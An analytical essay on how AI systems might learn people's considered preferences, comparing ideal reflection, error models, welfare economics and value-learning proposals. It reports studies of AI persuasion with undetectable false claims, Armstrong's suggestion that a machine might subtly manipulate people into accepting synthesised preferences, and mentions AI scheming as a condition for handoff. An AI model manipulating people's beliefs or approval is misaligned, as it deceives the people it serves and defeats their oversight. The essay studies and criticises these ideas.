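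Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, and their results bear on schemes in which someone consults copies of themselves. They instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let the judges discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't help the identical ones. Copies of one person might have the same problem, though copies of a language model are only a rough guide to how they would behave.

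### Splitting an argument among people

The best-known experiments on splitting up a question with human participants are older. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together judge the whole. They called this factored evaluation:

1. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
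2. The expert supports the claim with smaller claims, and supports those with short quotations from the review.
3. Another expert adds quotations that undermine the argument.
4. At least four people judge each step without seeing the other steps.
5. The procedure accepts the claim only if every step passes.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. The procedure was right 55% of the time when people saw only the main claim and had to guess, 65% when they also saw quotations supporting it directly, and 69% when the smaller claims were added. Calling every claim false would have been right about 51% of the time.

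These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose its strictness setting after seeing the results. The best setting for the longest arguments nearly gave the harshest judge of each step a veto. Three other settings gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67% on the same judgments. People also disagreed widely about individual steps.

Some mistakes came from dividing up the review at all. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sound like descriptions of teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that the activists were older (one was a college graduate, for instance), but no short quotation could correct the impression. Judges also tended not to notice when evidence they should have expected was missing. The same could happen if the woman split her lunch question into parts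 about health, money and pleasure, since what she likes about lunch may not belong to any of them.

Ought hoped that longer arguments and better instructions would improve accuracy. Wei Dai wrote in a comment on Owain_Evans's forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

### Questions without an answer key

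On political and moral questions, researchers can't score people's answers as right or wrong, but they can measure whether a change in those answers lasts and whether people approve of it.

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of the public before and after a meeting where participants get balanced briefing notes, talk in moderated small groups and question experts. One such poll, America in One Room, gathered about 500 American voters in Texas for a long weekend in 2019. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. A year later, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote. This is some evidence of a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that their opinions on each issue had stayed the same since the meeting, and even if they had, that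 wouldn't show that the new opinions were better.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in Britain in 2024, is designed to produce a statement that a divided group can accept. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them and selects one. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to converge. This is evidence that participants endorsed a shared text, not that it expressed each person's own considered preference, since someone can accept a compromise without changing their mind.

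Other methods help people put their values into words before a model learns from them. In moral graph elicitation (2024), a chatbot asks someone how an AI should respond to a dilemma, such as a request for advice about abortion, and keeps asking until they can state the value behind their answer. People then compare values and say which seem wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt that the process represented them well. Because this figure measures how people felt about the process, it gives little evidence about whether the chatbot uncovered their values or suggested them.

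### When help is persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems are very good at changing people's minds, which makes the chatbot's influence matter more. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, the study compared AI systems with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

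The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points. The AI still had an advantage of about 4 points after the debaters had practised against it and seen what it would have said in their place. Of the people who opposed a policy before talking with the AI, 48% supported it afterwards.

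The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

True and false claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So asking people whether they learned something from a conversation won't reveal whether it misled them.

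The change mostly faded. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

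A good helper and a skilful persuader can leave the same evidence, as with the novel that turns its readers into egoists. The woman may change her mind about doughnuts and report that she learned a great deal, whether the AI told her something she needed to know or gave her more arguments than she could weigh. The AI's designer can therefore partly decide what counts as her considered preference.

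### Telling the two apart

One test is to make the helper argue for the opposite side. If it can talk the woman into the doughnut as easily as into the salad, her verdict depends mostly on which side it took. Rahman and colleagues in effect ran this test when they assigned consultants to right and wrong answers. The 75% who moved towards the truth and the 51% who moved away from it suggest that people responded partly to the truth and partly to the consultant. The test is harder to interpret for the choice of lunch, because if the case for salad worked better, that might be because salad suits her or because she would be embarrassed to argue against it.

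Giving the helper an opponent protects against one-sided arguments, but not against a weakness that both sides can exploit. If the woman always gives in to whoever makes more claims, a debate will favour the faster writer. Limiting the length and speed of messages would reduce that advantage, but it might also remove information she needs. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether extra claims persuade people by informing them or just by making a case look strong.

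Waiting to see whether a change of mind lasts isn't a decisive test either. A change that later disappears looks more like the effect of a conversation than a considered preference, but people also forget good reasons. Some manipulation has lasting effects, and in the persuasion experiments the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did.

Designers could also test a helper on questions with known answers. They could mix false claims with true ones and see which change people's minds. They would then trust the helper with questions about what people want, such as what to have for lunch, only if it made people more accurate on the factual questions. This is probably the most useful of these tests, since it can catch a helper that succeeds by misleading people. It still assumes that whatever helps people judge facts also helps them decide what to want, and designers can't check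 that assumption with any score.

A different safeguard is to ask people which processes they would accept before any helper has had a chance to influence them. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2023) reports a survey of 1,000 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Each was far more capable than any person and would carry out its instructions as intended. The survey asked how the system should get those instructions, and which version people would trust. The options were:

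- whatever the company that made it wants
- what a wide range of people say they prefer when the AI asks them
- the values of the people using it
- what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever action the AI believes will have the best outcome for society, after considering many possibilities

Letting the company decide did worst. The users' own values were popular for the assistant and the robot, but much less so for the government adviser. The last two options, labelled reflective in the survey, generally did better than the others, and the best outcome for society did well in every case.

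This result supports ideal reflection less strongly than it seems to. Only the option about a very long time to think refers to what people themselves would conclude. The most popular option leaves the AI to decide what is best, and few people would object to "the best societal outcome" without knowing what it is.

An earlier survey in the same series, also of about 1,000 Americans, asked whether people would accept outcomes they disliked. It described a future society of wise, well-informed and well-meaning people, with seven ways of making policy, including democracy, expert debate and thinking for a long time. Even if the result contradicted their own view on abortion, respondents on average leaned towards accepting it for six of the seven. But most expected these methods to produce results a little closer to their own views, and more than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their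 moral beliefs in the next ten years. They may have found it easy to agree to accept the results because they didn't expect to disagree with them.

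## How each approach relies on the other, and designs that combine or postpone them

A designer who makes sure the woman has eaten before she reflects on lunch is using a rough error model in which hunger distorts people's judgment. The other conditions of her quiet week depend on similar beliefs about how people go wrong. She gets several days because people in a hurry overlook things, an accurate summary because people act on false beliefs, and no visits from the doughnut shop because people give in to pressure.

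Error models also depend on reflection. Researchers can test an error model on simulated agents whose goals they chose, but they don't know in advance what the woman wants for lunch. To check a model that treats her impatience as a mistake, they have to ask someone whether it was one, and they would give more weight to an answer she had thought about than to one she gave while waiting in the queue.

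This is a vicious circle only if her verdict could never count against the error model. Suppose a designer is 50% confident that her impatience is a mistake. If it is, she will call the doorstep doughnut a lapse 90% of the time. If it isn't, she will still do so 20% of the time in an ordinary conversation. By Bayes' rule, hearing her call it a lapse raises the designer's confidence to 82%. But suppose the designer has arranged the reflection to suppress impatience, by feeding her, keeping her away from the shop and asking only about next week's lunches. She might then call the doughnut a lapse 85% of the time even if there were nothing wrong with her impatience, and her verdict would raise the designer's confidence only to 51%. (The calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether her impatience is a mistake, which not everyone accepts.)

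Some evidence avoids this circularity. Experimenters can test whether people who haven't slept make more arithmetic mistakes without knowing what anyone wants for lunch, and a designer can then require that she has slept. A few mistakes are also close to uncontroversial. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy companies that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier, and it seems safe to assume that they would rather pay less.

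With a few fixed points like these, a designer can work back and forth between the two approaches. The designer might start by listing haste and hunger as sources of error and arrange the reflection to avoid both. The woman might agree about haste, reject the point about hunger because she always eats lunch hungry, and add that she orders salads partly to impress her colleagues. The designer then changes the list, and next time she reflects in private and before lunch. Astronomers do something similar when they use optics to correct what they see through a telescope, and use what they see to find faults in its lenses. But they can also point the telescope at a distant building and walk over to check. A designer can similarly check for mistakes about facts, but has no such check on how much ten pleasant minutes should count against a sluggish afternoon. On that question, the result may depend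 on the list the designer started with.

### Judging welfare from inconsistent choices

Economists have the same difficulty when they evaluate a tax or a pension scheme. Since Vilfredo Pareto, they have mostly judged such policies by people's own preferences rather than by a planner's idea of what is good for them, as Woodford (2017) notes in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*. This approach works less well when people's choices conflict.

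Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare from choices without asking what goal lies behind them. They describe a decision as a pair, (X, d), where X is the set of options. The other part, d, is an "ancillary condition", meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how a planner evaluates the options. The order of a menu is an example. The method has two steps:

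1. Decide which situations count as evidence about welfare. An analyst might discard those that confuse or manipulate the person.
2. Rank x above y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y in any remaining situation where x is available.

This ranking can't be circular, even if the person's choices are. Suppose the shop adds soup, and the woman picks salad over soup, soup over a doughnut, and a doughnut over salad. A machine that relied on these three choices could keep swapping her lunch forever. But she also has to choose something when all three are on the menu. If she takes the salad, the rule no longer ranks the doughnut above it, because she has chosen salad with a doughnut available.

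The general proof uses the same idea. In a circle, every option has another ranked above it, so she could never choose any of them from a menu containing them all. Since she must choose something, there can be no circle. The proof assumes that the remaining situations include every finite menu. The rule also never overrules a choice that the analyst has kept as evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer options.

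In a simplified version of the woman's original choices, she always takes the doughnut at the door and always orders salad a day ahead. If both settings count, the rule can't rank the two lunches. The rule ranks the salad higher if the analyst discards her choices at the door, and the doughnut higher if the analyst discards her advance orders. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a very similar reversal. They write that some people would trust the earlier choice because the person makes it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy" and prefer to leave the ranking open.

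In her actual record, one of her ten advance orders was a doughnut, so the rule doesn't rank the salad higher even after the analyst discards everything she chose at the door. The analyst could ignore that order as a slip, but that would be using an error model.

The rule can still be useful. If she always chooses the lighter doughnut over the original in both settings, the machine can replace the original with the lighter one without assuming anything about her impatience.

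Hunger is harder to classify as part of the lunch or part of the choosing. One test Bernheim and Rangel suggest is whether a condition would change if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour wouldn't change, so it belongs to the option, whereas "chosen by her at the door" belongs to the choosing because it would no longer be true if a machine chose. They count hunger as relevant to welfare, so they describe an option by what someone eats in each state of hunger. In the Amsterdam study, though, people's hunger while choosing affected what they ordered for a week later. By the same test, that hunger seems to belong to the choosing, because a machine ordering for them wouldn't be hungry.

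### Modelling the decision instead

In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for modelling how people decide over a "model-less" approach, though they acknowledge that modelling brings its own problems. They propose one such model in *Categorize then choose*, where people sort the options into categories before choosing. The model rules out certain patterns of reversal, so observing one of those patterns would prove it wrong.

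The soup example shows what a model can add. Suppose that whenever soup is available, the woman thinks of lunch as a sit-down meal and doesn't consider doughnuts at all. This explains all four of her choices if she likes doughnuts best, then salad, then soup:

- **Salad or soup:** she takes the salad, which she prefers.
- **Soup or doughnut:** she doesn't consider the doughnut, so she takes the soup.
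- **Salad or doughnut:** without soup on the menu, she considers both and takes the doughnut.
- **All three:** she doesn't consider the doughnut, and prefers the salad to the soup.

The never-chosen rule ranks soup above doughnuts because she never takes a doughnut when soup is available, whereas the model ranks soup last. If she has ordered soup and the machine can replace it with a doughnut, it should make the swap according to the model but not according to the rule. The model gives the better answer if it describes her attention correctly, but if she dislikes eating a doughnut beside someone with hot soup, the swap would be a mistake.

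Both methods can give a definite answer to the original lunch question once the analyst adds a judgment about her choices:

| Method | Judgment the analyst adds | What the machine should buy at the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-chosen rule | None | No ranking |
| Never-chosen rule | Choices at the door don't count, and the one doughnut she ordered ahead was a slip | Salad |
| Never-chosen rule | Advance orders don't count, and the two salads she chose at the door were slips | Doughnut |
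| Model of her decisions | Her impatience is a mistake | Salad |
| Model of her decisions | Her guilt when planning is a mistake | Doughnut |

Bernheim and Rangel argue that a utility function fitted to someone's choices only summarises them, so it can't show which of two conflicting choices to respect. Her lunch choices support this argument, since the three explanations fitted them equally well. Their rule avoids judging which choice to respect, but only by leaving the question unanswered.

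In practice, economists often make the judgment by convention. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral incentive compatibility and empirically informed welfare analysis*, describes a growing practice of modelling people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Sometimes those forces include preferences that researchers judge irrelevant to welfare and exclude from their measure of it. Impatience is a common example. Many economists use a model in which people give extra weight to the present, as the woman does when she halves the value of everything later. They then often judge welfare by the "long-run criterion", which ignores that extra weight and so favours the salad in her case.

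Politicians may not share this convention. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on how German legislators weigh conflicting preferences, and found no support for the long-run criterion when the conflict was within one person. Economists therefore can't assume that everyone accepts the criterion. The result doesn't show that impatience is a reasonable preference, though, since legislators can be wrong about other people's welfare.

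In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira compares several ways to decide which choices to trust, using the example of Norah and her snacks. One is to trust only choices that stay the same across time and context, but this doesn't settle which snack is better for her. Another is to trust the choices people make after rational deliberation. This is close to ideal reflection, and it needs some way to tell which deliberation is rational.

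### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object to "preference purification", their term for any attempt to recover the preferences someone would have acted on without errors of reasoning. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell distorts people's choices, but they assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

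In one of their examples, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while others who received the mug first and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't show which price was the mistake. Infante and colleagues make the same point about the Amsterdam snacks. Even if it is irrational to let the time of ordering matter, that doesn't settle whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the right choice.

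The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as decisions that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This combines the two approaches, because it defines an error by an idealisation. But the woman at the door may already know all the facts and be paying attention. She wouldn't learn how much pleasure is worth by becoming more intelligent, and self-control would lead her to the salad only if her desire for salad is the one that ought to be in control.

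Infante and colleagues also distinguish being mistaken from wanting something that is bad for you. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate may be acting in the child's interests, but the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate is pleasant and the child wants it. A machine that swaps the woman's doughnut may likewise be acting in her interests rather than correcting a mistake.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are consistent with one another. On the structural view, the student's mug prices are inconsistent, and correcting them means making them consistent, without assuming that the student ever had a perfect reasoner inside them. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. The structural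 view is less helpful for choosing a price, since $3.12 in both situations is as consistent as $7.12 in both.

Ideal reflection is less exposed to the objection about hidden agents, because it depends on what the actual woman would conclude after more thought, and that conclusion doesn't have to exist inside her already. But if the ideal conditions include complete self-control, the approach still relies on a rational agent, whom it places in the future instead of inside her head.

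### Removing slips from a longer reflection

Christiano suggests combining the two approaches, using error models only where errors are fairly easy to recognise. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he proposes inferring what a person is trying to do at each step of their thinking and using this to remove slips. The person's considered preference is then the verdict they reach after a long deliberation with the slips removed.

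Suppose the woman spends a week thinking about lunch. On Tuesday she tries to add up what each lunch costs her in a year and leaves out a zero. On Wednesday she starts listing the good points of doughnuts, takes a phone call and forgets the last two. A machine can work out what she was trying to do and correct both mistakes without knowing whether she prefers salad, because each one goes against what she wanted at that moment.

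This matters more the longer she thinks. If each step has a 2% chance of a slip that spoils the conclusion, her chance of completing 200 steps without one is less than 2%. If the machine catches 19 slips out of 20, that chance rises to about 82%. But the machine can also "correct" steps that were sound. If it does this to one step in 200, she has a 63% chance of at least one wrong correction during the week, and if these corrections all lean the same way, they could change her verdict.

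Christiano presents the method as an addition to other improvements, such as more time, a large group of advisers and automated tools. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the method, because it covers the goal of adding up a column of figures as much as the goal of a good life. But the assumptions the method needs are much less controversial, since hardly anyone would argue that she wanted to miss the zero.

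Slips are harder to correct when they might be part of the thinking. Suppose that whenever she tries to read about blood sugar, her mind wanders to the doughnuts her grandmother used to make. The machine might steer her back to reading, since that was her immediate aim, but the memory may be her best evidence about why doughnuts matter to her. A cautious designer could have the machine correct only the slips she recognises as soon as it points them out, but then she would keep the ones she can't recognise.

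### Building a goal from partial preferences

Armstrong responded to his own theorem by looking for preferences in people's thoughts rather than in their behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he says people use small mental models of parts of the world and judge some outcomes in them as better than others. Someone thinking about going to the cinema might picture the evening with and without a friend, and prefer it with the friend. He calls this a partial preference because the model leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong acknowledges that treating such judgments as the starting point for working out what a person wants is a normative assumption.

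His research agenda combines these pieces into a utility function:

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. Short hypothetical questions can bring out preferences they aren't currently thinking about, but long conversations might create new ones.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered.
3. Add together the preferences about the world, weighted by strength.
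4. Combine preferences about what kind of person to be in a way that doesn't sacrifice any of them completely.
5. Let preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of the others.

The fourth step needs a different rule because adding scores can favour extremes. Suppose the woman wants to be someone who enjoys life and someone with self-control. One way of living scores 9 on enjoyment and 0 on self-control, and another scores 4 on each. Adding the scores favours the first, by 9 to 8. A rule that gives the most weight to the lowest score favours the second.

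Her lunch shows how meta-preferences can change the result. Suppose she gives the doughnut 6 points for pleasure, and the salad 3 for a livelier afternoon, 2 for her health and 2 for impressing her colleagues.

| Stage | Doughnut | Salad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add her partial preferences | 6 | 7 |
| She doesn't want to care what colleagues think, so remove those 2 points | 6 | 5 |
| She also wants to be less greedy, so reduce pleasure by a quarter | 4.5 | 5 |

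The preferred option changes from the salad to the doughnut and back to the salad. Armstrong's procedure handles meta-preferences in order of level, so each can adjust those below it without circularity. But the final answer still depends on how much the person's wish to be less greedy reduces the value of pleasure.

The agenda draws on both approaches. It removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, as an error model would. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps the desires for happiness and respect but drops the desire to date that person. The agenda also uses meta-preferences, which partly serve the purpose of reflection by letting people object to some of their own desires.

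Armstrong deliberately stops short of full ideal reflection, though. He told the Future of Life Institute that he distrusts procedures that only test whether a person with the final values would approve of them, because someone's values could change almost without limit before passing that test. He wants a consistent result that isn't too far from where the person started, and the designer has to judge how far is too far. He doesn't give the starting person a veto, since some of their preferences will depend on false beliefs or be too vague to keep unchanged.

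He aims for an adequate result, not a perfect one, and expects that several versions of the procedure would achieve it. If a small change to the procedure led to disaster, he would take that as a sign of a flaw in the whole approach. When he published the agenda, he gave it a little over a 10% chance of being a workable route to safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing ideas that would help other methods. *Full toy model for preference learning* tries the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and notes that there may be a cleaner way of combining those preferences.

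Critics doubt the second step most. Someone may value happy experiences without knowing how to tell whether an unfamiliar machine or creature has them. Extending that preference to every possible world means solving a hard philosophical problem, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. Another commenter pointed out that once designers have chosen a procedure, there are no separate "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong accepts this, and says he is constructing a person's preferences rather than discovering them.

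The obvious remaining check is the person's own approval. But Armstrong expects people to rebel when a machine announces their true preferences and, worryingly, suggests that if the result were safe enough, the machine might subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A commenter objected that people who found out would trust the machine less, and asked why they shouldn't change the result if they wanted to. The objection seems right, because approval produced by the machine is no longer evidence that the procedure worked.

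### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges an assumption behind most of these designs, that an AI system will be safe and act on our values if it follows human preferences. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values. The woman might call a Friday doughnut a treat and a doorstep doughnut greedy. Each word both describes and judges what she is doing, and a ranking of doughnuts and salads leaves out both the description and the judgement.

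The paper also argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Suppose the woman could spend her lunch hour with her father or at the gym, and prefers neither. If the two were worth exactly the same to her, adding a free coffee at the gym would make her prefer the gym, because she likes coffee. If she still has no preference, no pair of numbers can represent how she values the two options. An error model built on a reward function would have to treat her response to the coffee as a mistake or random noise.

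Ideal reflection can cope better, since she could conclude that neither is better and ask the machine not to rank them. But it loses this advantage in versions such as Christiano's formal definition, where the simulated person has to output a number or a utility function. Armstrong defends utility functions because he expects them to stay stable when an AI modifies itself, whereas other forms of preference might drift. That may be a good practical reason to give a machine a utility function, but it isn't evidence that people have one.

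*Beyond Preferences* also questions whether rational people or machines have to maximise expected utility. One alternative is to hold an AI to the standards of a role, much as customers expect a waiter to be honest and attentive without first working out everything they value. This could be enough for simple transactions such as buying lunch. But people would still have to agree on the standards, and some standards depend on a view of what counts as a mistake. For example, a waiter who refuses to serve a drunk customer another drink is deciding which of the customer's requests to respect.

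### Leaving the question for later

Designers could avoid most of these problems for now by building machines that don't need to know what people ultimately want. Christiano describes two extremes. An ambitious value learner could go on pursuing someone's goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the civilisation people would want. A narrow one learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday that doesn't inconvenience anyone, or wants to fix a bug without creating new ones. It corrects only mistakes that its user would recognise.

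A narrow machine might reserve a salad when the woman at the shop orders one, warn her that salads usually run out by one o'clock, and bring her a doughnut when she asks for one. It would leave her to decide whether she eats too many doughnuts.

Christiano himself raises the main objection, that correcting simple errors doesn't go far enough. A very capable machine could make long-term plans far better than any person's, and people will eventually want to use that ability. He answers that many useful goals are clear even when ultimate values aren't. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources, and learn more about the world and about what they want. A machine could use its full ability to pursue these goals, so its users needn't fall behind competitors while they think about their values. It could also keep asking them questions as circumstances change.

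He adds that people working with AI assistants may be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves, in which case the assistants would only need to help with each short-term goal. Arbital's essay concludes that narrow value learning would make even superintelligent systems much simpler to control, though nobody yet understands the connection well.

Christiano later argued that an AI needn't share the preferences people would have on reflection, but must be competent and help them stay in control while they reflect however they choose. A critic replied that failing to work out someone's reflective preferences is itself a kind of incompetence, and may come with other kinds. Christiano compared the AI to a toaster or a physics textbook, which people use safely without any theory of how its maker thinks. The critic answered that we have long experience with toasters and textbooks, and no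 enemy superintelligence is trying to exploit a subtle mistake in them. Experience with today's AI assistants would be weaker evidence about systems facing such an adversary.

"Staying in control" is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose a machine manages the woman's savings through a forty-year plan that involves hundreds of companies and contracts she can't follow. She can cancel it whenever she likes, but only the machine can tell her what she would lose, so she probably has less control than she had over lunch. To decide whether the arrangement is acceptable, the designer needs some idea of what she would say if she understood it.

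Some decisions also can't wait. Decisions about how to divide up resources in space, or whether AI systems have rights, may be hard to reverse, and doing nothing may also settle these questions. Christiano himself expects influence to shift partly through forces people don't endorse, such as an advantage for whoever expands fastest. Cautious people could try to make a deal with faster-expanding competitors, but competitors who expect to win have little reason to accept one.

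In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further and argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, because these could become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Speed is the most direct challenge to postponement, because some threats during very rapid technological change may require a response faster than any person can decide.

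That is a strong argument for delegating some urgent decisions, but a much weaker one for delegating the question of what people ultimately want. People could give a machine authority to stop an attack and still keep the long-term questions for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who keep those questions probably won't think about them, so postponing them means nobody ever answers them. Most people spend little time working out how to do the most good, and often carry on with things they believe are wrong.

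The essay doesn't recommend handing over control until there is strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming. The systems would also need consistent preferences that change only for good reasons, and a record of success with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge whether the systems had become better at philosophy than the best humans. The essay also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of nearby resources and AI systems decide what happens in distant parts of space.

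Developers could affect the outcome through the documents that set out how their models should behave. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these documents should commit a model to the true moral theory if there is one, or otherwise to a reasonable compromise between theories, and approves of Anthropic's language on this point.

The compromise would work like a parliament in which each view gets seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. If half of all people would judge a population by its total welfare, that view would get half the seats. To allocate the seats, someone would first have to specify the ideal conditions, and the machine would then have to predict what billions of people would conclude under them.
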